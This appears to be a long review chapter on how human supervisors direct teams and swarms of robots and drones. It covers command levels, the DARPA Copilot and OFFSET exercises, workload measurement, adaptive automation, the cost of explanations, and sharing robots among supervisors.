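A supervisor can plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, presumably the play itself and the four points. If the supervisor lets the software choose the aircraft, the number of selections does not depend on the size of the team. Specifying each aircraft's route would make the effort proportional to team size again.

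Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, which a supervisor can combine. In the mine, they might look like this:

| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | Get photographs of the whole side tunnel |
| A plan | Send one robot through the gap, then a second to relay its signal |
| Something to avoid | Keep out of the flooded section |
| Something to include | Bring the photographs back into radio range every 20 minutes |
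| A policy | Exploring a new tunnel is worth more than checking an old one again |

For the first four, the software must either carry out the instruction or report that it can't. A policy is for situations the supervisor can't foresee in detail. It gives each outcome a value, so the software can compare options by adding up the values. The aircraft prototype accepted only plans and things to include.

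The main drawback of a short command is its lower precision. A pilot can quickly order an unmanned aircraft to scout an area, but then cannot choose its route or speed. Miller and colleagues suggest that a senior commander with many aircraft might work only at the upper levels of the hierarchy, while a junior one with a few might check the details.

### Tests of team commands

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, conclude that delegation is a viable way to improve performance while keeping workload manageable. Their prototype and example of its use show that the approach is workable, but not that people do better with it. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) provides more evidence, from four experiments with 80 people, although its team commands were much simpler than Miller's plays.

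In one experiment, 11 people directed three simulated robots that had to catch three opponents in a maze. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same time to catch it. At random intervals, each person had to stop and play Tetris. One command sent the whole team to a chosen point, roughly keeping its current formation.

Very few people used this team command when the robots simply stopped on arrival. Those who did were effective while directing the robots, but not while playing Tetris. More people used it when the robots began searching or chasing on their own after arriving. With the command added to these automatic behaviours, the robots met opponents less often while the person was directing them, but much more often while the person was playing Tetris. People also spent more of their time planning, and their plans worked better while they were away. The robots therefore need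 something sensible to do after carrying out the command if it is to work while the supervisor is busy elsewhere.

Another experiment tested how much control people should have over individual robots within a team plan. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to reach different places at the same time or in a set order, while avoiding danger as far as possible. One of the four displays was a map where people could change one robot's path, and the software adjusted the other robots' paths to keep the timing right. The other three displays let people choose arrival times, levels of risk or both, and the software worked out the paths.

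People rated the map as significantly harder to use on the NASA-TLX, and the plans they made with it exposed the robots to more danger. They were faster with the map only when some areas were off limits. The comparison somewhat favoured the other displays, because two of them showed risk as a number and plans were judged by their risk. Still, it suggests that supervisors of a coordinated team should adjust settings that affect the whole plan, such as its timing, before moving individual robots.

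### Directing a swarm

Systems that assign roles to robots, like Playbook, need a lot of communication. Sycara and Lewis expected this to make them too slow for very large teams, although supervisors have since used plays in exercises with over 100 robots. In a swarm, each robot follows simple rules and reacts to its neighbours, so adding robots does not slow coordination. But the designers fix the swarm's behaviour in advance, so a supervisor can't easily change it during a mission.

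Sycara and Lewis report an experiment on two ways to influence a swarm. Thirty-two people helped simulated robots collect information that appeared at random places. With selection, a person drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them a behaviour, such as spreading out or moving to a point. With beacons, the person placed markers on the map that influenced any robot within range until the person moved or removed the markers.

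The researchers used five environments, ranging from open space to one with many obstacles, walls and hallways. For comparison, they also ran the swarm with a simple program in which robots wandered at random unless they were close enough to collect something.

The program did better than people in open space. As the environments became more complex, people's results fell less than the program's, and people who used selection overtook it. People also did better with selection than with beacons. One likely reason is that a beacon keeps affecting robots that happen to pass by, while selection affects only the robots the person has picked. All the participants were novices, so practice might reduce the difference. They mostly used three behaviours (wandering, moving towards a point and spreading out) and hardly ever told robots to stop.

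Selecting robots in groups also keeps the effort manageable. Drawing a rectangle around 50 robots takes no longer than drawing one around five, so effort depends on the number of groups. It becomes proportional to the number of robots only if the supervisor keeps dividing the groups until each contains a single robot.

Human direction also helped more in difficult places during the Brisbane missions. Overall, teams covered 17,714 square metres when operators could direct them and 15,937 when they could not. Direction made the biggest difference on the course with the narrow passage, while on the third course teams covered the same area with or without it.

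### Losing track of individual agents

High-level commands can make problems harder to notice. In another of Goodrich and colleagues' experiments, 16 people guided a simulated robot while doing arithmetic. Without an alarm, they took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot if it was following waypoints than if they were steering it. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. Designers who raise the level of the commands should therefore also improve the alarms.

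Supervisors may also find it harder to judge whether the agents are doing well. One Brisbane operator thought the paths the robots had chosen would leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. If the operator had been allowed to correct them, the correction might have made things worse.

Short commands also leave a lot unsaid. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that people fill the gaps in an instruction with shared assumptions, which machines have only if someone builds them in. A supervisor who orders the robots to search the side tunnel probably assumes that none of them will park in its only exit. Miller suggests that software should warn the supervisor before starting a play that conflicts with such a basic assumption, for example a play that would leave an aircraft short of fuel.

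It can also be difficult to correct one agent without disrupting the team. If the supervisor takes robot 2 off its task to send it through the gap, the software has to give that task to another robot. It also must not call robot 2 back a minute later, even if a different task now looks more suitable. The CSIRO system let operators assign tasks directly as well as mark regions, so they could redirect one robot without giving an order meant for all of them.

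### When agents depend on one another

A supervisor doesn't have to coordinate dependent agents by hand if the agents coordinate themselves. For example, three robots can move in a triangle while the supervisor steers only the leader and the other two maintain their distance from it. Steering all three takes the same effort as steering one, until a follower gets stuck. Some AI agents now direct other agents in a similar way.

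When a fault forces the whole formation to stop, several robots may request help for that same fault. A queue that treats each request as a separate problem wastes the supervisor's time, and the robots that still work stand idle while the supervisor looks for the cause.

Kaminka and Elmaliach, in *Single Operator, Multiple Robots*, tested whether these idle robots could help. Twenty-five novices worked with three Sony robot dogs in a triangular formation. The researchers disabled one dog, and the task was to get another within 35 centimetres of it. They compared four methods:

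- The person steered one working dog at a time while the other waited.
- The two working dogs searched by themselves.
- The dogs searched until the person took control of one, and then the other stopped.
- The dogs searched, and one continued even while the person steered the other.

Dogs searching for a disabled teammate first went to where it should have been in the formation. If it was not there, they searched in a spiral. The researchers put the disabled dog close to that position, behind another dog or completely out of place.

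The last method was the fastest, or about as fast as any other, in all three positions, but it was significantly faster than steering by hand only when the disabled dog was completely out of place. In that position, its times also varied about half as much (a standard deviation of 7.9 seconds, compared with 15.9 for steering by hand). When the dog was close to its expected position, steering by hand gave more consistent times (a standard deviation of 7.7 seconds, compared with 11.3).

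The dogs used their knowledge of the formation to turn in the right direction immediately, while the person could recognise the disabled dog from a distance wherever it was. However, *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, by Kaminka and Elmaliach, includes an earlier test with eight people in which the shared search was slightly slower than steering by hand in the hardest position.

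The earlier study also tested a display of how well the team was coordinated. It showed each follower as a dot, placed by its angle and distance from the leader, which made it easy to spot a robot falling behind. People lost the formation less often with this display than with only the robots' camera pictures. On an easy course, they did best with the display and all three camera pictures. On a course with an obstacle, they did best with the display and only the leader's picture, perhaps because the other two were distracting.

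### Copilot in the DARPA contest

Many of a supervisor's tasks have little to do with choosing goals. Before a robot could enter the course in the DARPA contest, someone had to switch it on, start its software and check its sensors. These tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots. At an earlier event, Team CoSTAR used paper checklists, and *NeBula* reports that the team's supervisors were so busy remembering tasks that they had trouble keeping an overview of the mission.

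The team then developed Copilot, software that schedules tasks for the robots and the supervisor together, treating the supervisor as another team member. Copilot carries out some tasks automatically, depending on how much autonomy the team allows.

The first version of the software mostly shifted work instead of reducing it. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022) explain in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* that people no longer had to remember the tasks but still had to start most of them, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they were done. The task list also became unwieldy as the number of robots grew.

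The improved version automated many more tasks. Four robots needed about 60 tasks before and during deployment, and Copilot updated the schedule about every 1.5 seconds. It retried failed tasks several times before alerting the supervisor, and it could extend deadlines when the schedule no longer worked. The supervisor still had to approve sending each robot into the course.

At the earlier event, the team took more than 5.5 minutes on average to get each robot onto the course. In one run at the final, six robots entered in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In the other two runs, the first three robots took less than a minute each.

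This is a large improvement, but Copilot was not the only change. The team had also built a new interface inspired by strategy games and had another year of practice. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) credits Copilot and the interface together with faster deployment and more time for searching. The interface put robot status, the map and detected objects in one program. Its designers aimed to cut the time for reviewing an object from about 90 seconds to 15, so that the supervisor could check nearly six times as many in the same time. Kaufmann and colleagues left a proper assessment of workload for later, so the results show faster deployment but not how much easier the job became.

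In the last run, the supervisor went back to an older program to see the robots' maps of dangerous terrain, which the new interface did not show. An interface for high-level commands should still give access to the details supervisors need when something unusual happens.

### Choosing a level for each task

A supervisor does not have to use the same level of command for everything. *Designing by Degree* compares three arrangements for uncrewed naval vessels: delegating tasks, delegating goals, and using different levels for different stages of a decision. Experts thought that the mixed arrangement was the most realistic. This is an opinion about designs and not a test of performance, but it fits the experience of the robot teams. A designer can choose the levels as follows:

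1. List the supervisor's tasks and time each one with three agents and with six. If the time stays about the same, the command level is probably high enough. If it doubles or more than doubles, look for a higher level.
2. If the time more than doubles, find out how the agents depend on one another. Let them handle that coordination themselves and give the supervisor a few settings for the whole team, such as arrival time. If the agents can't do this, keep the team very small.
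3. If the time roughly doubles, ask whether it matters to the supervisor which agent does the task. If it doesn't, use a region or team order. If it sometimes does, use a play that lets the supervisor name an agent or set limits.
4. Check that the software has reliable, recent information about everything that affects the choice. If important information is missing, let the software suggest an agent and the supervisor confirm it.
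5. Decide which steps need human approval, and automate the routine steps around them. Count how many clicks and confirmations remain, because a system that needs constant confirmation may only shift the work.
6. Give the supervisor a quick way to take over a single agent, and make sure that the software reassigns its task and does not undo the correction.
7. Test the commands in the most difficult environment the agents are likely to meet, with at least one broken agent. Record how often people use each command, since they may ignore one that leaves the agents idle afterwards.

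For the six robots in the mine, this might lead to the following choices:

| Task | Command level |
|---|---|
| Exploring the eastern tunnels | The supervisor marks a region and the robots divide it up |
| Placing a radio relay | The supervisor chooses the spot and the software chooses the robot |
| Getting robot 2 through the gap | The supervisor sets a waypoint, or steers if that fails |
| Finding out why robot 5 has stopped | The nearest robot goes to look at it automatically, and the supervisor checks the pictures |
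| Moving the fallen beam | Two robots coordinate their pushing, and the supervisor starts and stops them |
| Confirming a possible survivor | The supervisor checks each photograph |

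## Measuring workload and responding when it changes

A command level that suits the supervisor at the start of a mission may not suit them an hour later, when two robots have stopped and 40 photographs are waiting. To adjust the level during the mission, a designer needs to know the supervisor's current workload. Counting the robots is not enough, because workload also depends on the person and can change during a shift even if the number of robots stays the same.

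### Four ways to measure load

The most direct way to measure workload is to ask people about it. Questionnaires at the end of a task miss changes from moment to moment, as *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* notes for monitoring work, so experimenters sometimes also ask for quick ratings during the task. Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020), in *SAHRTA*, used both methods with people who did simulated aircraft tasks with or without an adaptive system. During the busiest periods, people with the system rated their workload significantly lower (15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 18.7). Their scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire at the end were nearly the same as those of people without the system (60.2 and 60.0).

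Quick ratings interrupt the supervisor, who has the least time to answer when the load is highest. Questions can also wake someone up during a monotonous task and so change their workload, according to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*.

A secondary task measures a supervisor's spare capacity. The supervisor might press a button whenever a small light comes on, and slower presses would suggest that the robots are taking up more of their attention. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* identifies secondary tasks and questionnaires as the two most common methods in its field. But responding to the light adds work, and a supervisor who is looking for survivors may sensibly ignore it. It is less intrusive to use a real job that can wait as the secondary task, such as reviewing photographs in the Brisbane missions.

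The designer can also log the supervisor's behaviour, such as how quickly they answer requests or how many robots they leave waiting. This adds no work for the supervisor, but people often keep up their performance by trying harder, so the results may look fine until they can't try any harder. Simple counts are also crude. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* notes that the number of aircraft a controller monitors, for example, often reveals little about short-term changes in load.

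Body signals include heart rate, breathing, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity. Sensors can record them continuously without the supervisor having to do anything. But the signals are ambiguous, because a faster heartbeat may come from mental effort, fear, tiredness or a walk across the room.

*Human Mental Workload* lists four common criteria for a workload measure: it should respond to changes in workload, identify their cause, give repeatable results and capture workload itself. A single overall score is weakest at identifying the cause. Heard and colleagues describe a person who must pass on vital information while alarms are sounding. A high overall score might prompt a system to automate more of the driving, which would not reduce the noise. Replacing the alarms with on-screen messages would help immediately.

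### The final OFFSET exercise

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the final field exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA program on robot swarms in cities. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Their team, led by the company Raytheon BBN, had to gather information, find a target and secure it. Printed tags on walls and boxes represented fighters, explosives and civilians, and some tags could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

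Two people took turns as swarm commander. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface three to eight hours a week. They wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and they could not see the real vehicles. For each shift, the team brought 27 to 140 real drones and ground robots to the town and often added simulated ones, which the commander directed in the same way.

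The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the commander released it in stages. The commander issued plays, such as surveying a building, to react to what the robots found, and could name the vehicles or let the software choose suitable ones nearby. Drones with low batteries flew back by themselves. Adams explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that workload spiked while a commander was preparing a play and dropped once they had issued it. Launching the mission plan hardly changed workload, since the commander only had to press a button.

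An experimenter asked the commander every ten minutes to rate their workload, stress and fatigue. An algorithm also estimated workload from its cognitive, speech, auditory, visual and physical components. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, neural networks turned the latest readings into an overall estimate. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and one of 25 or less as underload.

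Much of the data was missing. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers never measured the visual component. The microphone data were missing from several shifts. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values around the average of the good ones. For missing components, they used average values from an earlier model of one person supervising one aircraft:

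overall workload = 100 × (estimate from the measured components + averages for the missing ones) / 70.4,

where 70.4 is the highest overall value in that model.

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached the overload threshold and none fell into underload. At one estimate every five seconds, the commanders were overloaded for roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It occurred on a day of high winds and network failures, while the commander was trying to issue plays to 30 simulated vehicles through a system that kept breaking down.

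Four of the twelve shifts show how loosely the load followed the number of vehicles:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload | Average estimate | Average of the commander's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in a hotel conference room | 26 simulated | 9.5% | 51.9 | 22.1 |
| Visitors' day | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% | 50.5 | 43.9 |
| High winds and network failures | 30 to 125, real or simulated | 6.1% | 50.3 | 32.7 |
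| Two commanders at once (only one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% | 42.2 | 37.5 |

The hotel shift had the fewest vehicles of the four and the highest estimates of all twelve shifts, but the commander's ratings were the lowest of the twelve. The estimates may be wrong, because the only live data that day came from the chest strap, or the commander may have underrated the effort. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

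On visitors' day, the commander sent out as many vehicles as possible for the first 35 minutes, and 16% of the workload estimates from that period showed overload. The longest period of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many drones needed new batteries. Keeping track of the agents took more effort than commanding them, as in Olsen and Wood's breakdown of the job.

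Stress may have contributed even to this spell. At 10:43, the overall estimate was 60.6, just above the threshold, and the physical component was the highest, at 62.8. The commander was moving far too little to explain that physical estimate, which Adams and colleagues attribute to stress and fatigue. An hour later, averaging masked a high speech estimate of 72.8. The overall estimate was only 48.3 because the commander was barely moving.

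The 3% figure could therefore be too high, because stress inflated the physical component, or too low, because the visual component stayed at an average value throughout. Vision was probably a large part of the job. One commander thought it made up 35% of their workload, more than any other component.

The result also depends on the threshold, which came from laboratory work with a single simulated aircraft. On visitors' day, the estimates averaged 50.5 with a standard deviation of 6.25. If they were roughly normally distributed, a threshold of 55 would have classified nearly a quarter of them as overload.

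The ratings also had gaps. On the windy day, the experimenter was distracted and missed the one scheduled rating that would have coincided with a high estimate. No rating covered the minutes when drones began falling out of the sky.

### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

The headline of Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) is accurate in a narrow sense. On visitors' day, one commander used 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, some of them simulated, but not all at the same time. On the windy day, one commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, all of them simulated. Simulated vehicles never blocked one another and always carried out their orders, which real ones often failed to do. The largest swarm, with 140 real vehicles, had two commanders.

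The ratio of 100 robots to one person also leaves out the people who supported the commander. Some swapped batteries and watched for safety hazards, another ran the software that passed commands to the vehicles, and someone walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. A team member told the commander which plays to issue, so the commander did not have to make every decision about the mission.

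Both commanders were experts who had helped build the system, so a newly trained firefighter might manage far fewer vehicles. Even so, one of them felt "red lined" when the software stopped choosing vehicles reliably. It was assigning real and simulated drones indiscriminately, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people in the launch area.

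The exercise also had no comparison condition, such as the same mission with 20 vehicles or without plays, and Adams and colleagues give no mission scores. We therefore can't tell whether the hundredth vehicle contributed anything, or whether a second commander would have achieved more. Adams presents the work as a first step. It does show that a supervisor can direct a large swarm without constant overload, provided that the vehicles operate on their own most of the time and the supervisor has plenty of help.

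The other OFFSET team, from the company Northrop Grumman, was more explicit about that help. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Over several years of exercises, the team had settled into five roles, each about as large as one person could handle without overload:

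- The swarm commander set the objectives, made and changed the mission plan, and led the team, but did not command the vehicles directly.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into commands, kept track of the situation and reported back to the commander.
- The swarm health engineer monitored the network and individual vehicles, and fixed problems remotely.
- The field operations officer was in charge of launching, recovering and maintaining the vehicles, and of safety.
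- Field support staff retrieved the vehicles and got them ready to go out again.

The "one user" was the swarm operator. In the mine, that person would not have to decide which tunnel matters most or diagnose robot 5's motor problem. A designer who copies the ratio of vehicles to operators also needs to copy the other four roles or replace them with reliable automation.

### When agents join or leave

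The number of agents often changes during a mission because robots fail, run out of power or arrive as reinforcements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect workload. They showed people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. People then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

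In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared ratings for the same swarm size after different previous clips. For example, they could compare ratings for 12 drones after a clip with 10, 12 or 14.

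Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. The pattern was clear for changes of two drones, weaker for changes of four (especially decreases) and gone for changes of eight or more. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but with changes of eight, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

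Hunt and colleagues interpret this as leftover load. In their view, someone who has been struggling with 14 drones does not relax immediately when two disappear, someone who moves up from 10 is eased in, and a large change makes people start afresh. But people may instead have started from their previous rating and adjusted it too little, which would keep ratings high after a small decrease and low after a small increase. A large change would be too obvious for people to rely on their previous rating. The ratings alone fit both explanations equally well. The effects were also modest, and Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests.

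It still makes sense to add robots a few at a time where possible, and to wait before giving the supervisor a new job after a robot leaves. Hunt and colleagues also suggest deliberately using large changes to clear leftover load. Large increases are hard to recommend, since accuracy fell and some people described stress or panic. Nobody in these studies had to redirect a drone or remember its task, so the results may not carry over from watching a swarm to directing one.

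### Systems that adapt to the supervisor

Software that estimates workload during a mission can also respond to it, but it has to avoid underload as well as overload. Heard and colleagues' system, SAHRTA, estimates the same five components of workload as the OFFSET algorithm, which reused SAHRTA's neural networks. SAHRTA also predicts the person's performance one minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1.

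Its rules for automation are simple:

1. If the last three workload estimates are in overload, or predicted performance is below 0.70, the system takes over every task the person is not working on at the moment.
2. If the last three estimates are in underload, or predicted performance is above 0.85, it hands all the tasks back.

SAHRTA can also change how it communicates. It uses sound for a warning only if the person is not busy listening or speaking. If they are, it waits five seconds and then, if necessary, shows the warning only on the screen. When the person has no time to use the mouse, it lets them answer radio calls by voice.

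The test used four tasks from a standard simulation of supervising an aircraft: keeping a target centred, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering the radio. Each task had its own screen, and people had to walk between the screens. Ten people worked without SAHRTA for the whole 52.5-minute session. Eight others used two versions of SAHRTA, one in each half of the session.

During the busiest periods, overall performance averaged 0.56 without adaptation, 0.77 when the system only automated tasks, 0.72 when it only changed how it communicated, and 0.66 when it did both. Automated tasks did not count, so these scores cover different sets of tasks. The fair comparison is between 0.56 and 0.72, where people had the same tasks, and it suggests that better communication can help even if the person keeps all the work. However, only four people tried each of the versions that made a single change,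 and the voice control was partly simulated. The software detected that someone was speaking and assumed that they had given the right frequency.

In quiet periods, SAHRTA barely raised the workload (from 9.8 to 10.6 on a scale up to 62). It could hand the target-steering task back to the person, but it could not create radio calls or gauge faults. An adaptive system in the mine would have the same problem, since it cannot make a robot get stuck when the supervisor has too little to do.

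A cruder danger is that the system swings back and forth between taking over tasks and returning them. Suppose the supervisor has fallen behind and the software takes over everything except the photographs. Results improve because the software is doing most of the work. If it treats these results as a sign that the supervisor has spare capacity and hands everything back, the supervisor is soon overloaded again and has to find out again what each robot is doing. SAHRTA's second rule could cause this. Waiting for three estimates in a row and leaving a gap between 0.70 and 0.85 reduce needless switching, but they do not stop the software from treating results it produced as evidence of the supervisor's spare capacity.

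Heard and colleagues note that slower switching has a drawback too, because a system that reconsiders its decision every five minutes could leave someone overloaded for five minutes. They do not give a best rate, which probably depends on the job. It would be safer to start by moving one task at a time, rather than all of them, and returning it only when the supervisor accepts it.

### The cost of explanations

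Supervisors need to know why a robot has changed its behaviour, but every explanation takes time to read. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people recordings of four drones searching for a person. In each clip of about 90 seconds, one or two drones changed behaviour and gave a reason, such as mist making them fly lower and slower. Some of the explanations were wrong. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five clips, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

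The online workers rated their workload on a shortened NASA-TLX. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 for the two clips with one explanation, 74 for a clip with two correct explanations, and 86 and 84.5 for two clips in which two drones gave explanations and one explanation was wrong. Workload therefore rose with the number of explanations, but more was also happening in the clips with two, so some of the increase must have come from watching the events themselves.

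The amount of text affected understanding more than workload. When two things happened at once, 64% of the online workers understood both when the explanations were brief, compared with 48% when they were detailed. The clip with brief explanations had a slightly higher workload score (86), so a designer who looked only at workload would have seen no reason to shorten the text.

Explanations can also be convincing when they are wrong. Five of the seven experienced people believed a drone that had mistaken an object for a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people trust the drones too much, although they had no clip without explanations for comparison. When two events happened at once, only about a fifth of the online workers said they had checked both drones' video.

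They advise showing at most four pieces of information, leaving out details such as exact changes in speed, and prioritizing decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. The evidence should appear next to the claim. For robot 2, the display could show "Stopped: gap too narrow" beside a picture of the gap, which is enough for the supervisor to see that the robot would fit.

### Warning signs and responses

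No single measure is reliable enough to trigger a major change by itself. A combination can narrow down the cause, and the right response depends on it:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Robots wait longer while the supervisor is busy | Too many problems at once | Hold back new tasks and let robots with low stakes wait |
| Robots wait longer while the supervisor is doing little | The supervisor has not noticed them, or is thinking | Highlight the robot with the most at stake |
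| Photographs pile up while the robots do well | No spare capacity | Slow the search, or let software sort the photographs |
| The supervisor picks robots by hand for jobs that software usually assigns | The software lacks information, or the supervisor does not trust it | Correct the robots' status, for example by marking robot 5 as broken |
| Workload ratings fall while results get worse | The supervisor has given up on part of the job | Reduce the number of active robots |
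| Heart rate rises, but commands and waiting times stay normal | Stress, tiredness or movement | Ask the supervisor before changing anything |
| The supervisor answers slowly when little is happening | Boredom or fatigue | Offer one useful task, or a break |
| Robots' positions on the map are out of date | Network failure | Stop issuing new plays and have someone else repair the network |

Thresholds should come from each supervisor's own records. The two OFFSET commanders' average workload estimates differed by about five points across all shifts, so a shared threshold would have flagged one of them more often even on an ordinary day. The designer can record several normal missions, find moments when robots waited too long or the supervisor missed something, and check which measures changed beforehand.

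Conversation is often the easiest load to remove. Both OFFSET commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, especially when someone switched quickly between asking for information and giving new orders. During busy periods, one person can collect these messages and pass on only the urgent ones. If that is not enough, the system can postpone new tasks, and then park some of the robots somewhere safe. As the load falls, the supervisor should get work back gradually, with a short note on what each robot did in the meantime.

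## Sharing the agents among several supervisors

Parking some robots relieves an overloaded supervisor but slows the search. The alternative is to add a second supervisor. Suppose the mine now has twelve robots and two supervisors in the hut. They can split the robots, each taking the same six for the whole mission, or both look after all twelve and help whichever robot needs it next. Robotics papers call the split arrangement sectors or individual assignment, and the shared one a pool or call centre.

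### What changes when supervisors share

A supervisor who has six robots to themselves probably remembers sending robot 2 to the narrow gap, so they can switch back to it quickly. When supervisors share a pool of robots, someone else may have given robot 2 its last instruction, so the supervisor has to reconstruct more of the context.

Fixed groups also waste time because a free supervisor can't help a busy one. Suppose two supervisors have six robots each. If three of one supervisor's robots stop while the other's run smoothly, two robots wait even though a supervisor is free. Now suppose each group sends 10 requests an hour at random moments, and each request takes 3 minutes on average. Although each supervisor is busy only half the time, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 3 minutes with fixed groups, compared with 1 minute if the supervisors share all twelve robots.

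*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, cites a proof that a shared queue has a shorter average wait than separate queues, provided that requests arrive at random and people work equally fast either way. Equal speed matters a lot when there are two people. In the example, if each repair took about 40 seconds longer because the robots were unfamiliar, robots would be out of action as long with the pool as with fixed groups.

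Pooling also allows duplicated work, because both people may open the same robot or mark the same survivor, so the display has to show who is handling each robot. Responsibility is also less clear, because when a robot stops, each supervisor may assume the other has noticed, whereas in a fixed group one person is responsible for noticing. But a second supervisor may catch what the first one missed.

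### Two people and 24 search robots

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh found that people who set waypoints for 12 simulated search robots were at or over their limits. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) then gave each pair of people 24 robots. Pairs who split the robots between them did marginally better than pairs who shared them, searching a larger area but finding no more victims.

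The group also compared the two arrangements using robots that planned their own paths, but interpreted the results differently across its reports. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the effects of team organisation "equivocal". *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) concluded that the results favoured sharing. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reported that automatic path planning improved performance but might weaken situation awareness. According to Gao and colleagues, the 2011 study found no significant difference in performance between the arrangements, and slightly lower workload with the pool.

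The results may be unclear partly because people reorganised the pool themselves. In some pairs, both people took full authority over every robot. In others, one person led and the other assisted. Still others divided the robots between them, which turned the pool back into fixed groups.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 24 pairs, most of them strangers. Half the pairs split 24 robots and half shared them. The robots explored by themselves and the people looked for victims in the camera pictures, steering a robot if necessary to get a better view. Each pair did three 25-minute sessions with different prompts:

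- No prompts.
- A beep and a message after 30 seconds on one robot, suggesting a switch to another. People could ignore it.
- The same beep and message, followed 5 seconds later by a forced switch to a robot picked at random.

The arrangement had no significant effect on how many victims people found or missed, but it did change how they worked:

| Average per session | Split robots | Shared robots |
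|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent talking | 53 | 178 |
| Seconds spent steering robots by hand | 1,167 | 1,055 |
| Marks deleted from the map | 6.0 | 8.3 |

Pairs who shared the agents talked for about 12% of the session. This talk was at least partly useful, because the sharing pairs who talked more made fewer errors. Some of their extra deletions probably corrected a partner's mistakes, and others must have removed duplicate marks.

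People who shared the agents also gave lower NASA-TLX ratings, mainly for effort and frustration. In sharing pairs, the more heavily loaded member had a lower workload than their counterpart in split pairs, and the two members' victim counts differed more. This suggests that the faster person took on some of the slower person's work. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance (p = 0.042) implies, because the test seems to have treated all 144 ratings as independent when they came from only 24 pairs.

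The prompts did not change the number of victims found overall. People in pairs that split the robots marked a victim 88 seconds after it came into view when switches were suggested, 103 seconds when there were no prompts and 129 seconds when switches were forced. Those forced to switch probably needed time to get their bearings after being moved to a random robot. In Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli's *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, an earlier report on the experiment, sharing pairs found the most victims with forced switches. However, this interaction was marginally significant only after the researchers left out the first session.

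A random switch is a poor test of how well software could share agents among supervisors. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assigns people to robots by a priority score, based on whether a robot is stuck, how uncertain it is and how likely it is to fail. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. In simulations of 100 robots that learned from the help they received, the best method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. The model assumes that all supervisors give equally good help.

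Gao and colleagues explored those differences in a simulation. When one person took up to six times as long per task as their partner, the slower person was busy about three times as much if the robots were split between them, but only about 1.5 times as much if they shared the robots. Teams that shared robots also missed fewer victims as the slow person got slower. But when tasks arrived evenly and one person sometimes slacked off, splitting the robots spread the work more fairly. Sharing is therefore most useful when the work is uneven or unpredictable, and two people with steady, similar workloads may gain nothing from it.

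### Why spare capacity can help

A second supervisor can help without increasing the number of agents at work. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs. The participants directed six simulated robots that searched buildings for bombs, and half of the groups also directed eight that swept the ground for mines.

In the version with mines, pairs found an average of 30.5 mines in 20 minutes and people working alone found 28. Most mines were near the entrances to buildings, and the rest were hard to find however many people looked. But working in pairs left people with more spare capacity. Each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure.

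Pairs did better when one member specialised in the mine-sweeping robots. The more unevenly they divided these robots, the more mines they found (a correlation of 0.89). The evidence is weak because there were so few pairs, but it suggests dividing a mixed team by type of robot rather than giving each person some of each type.

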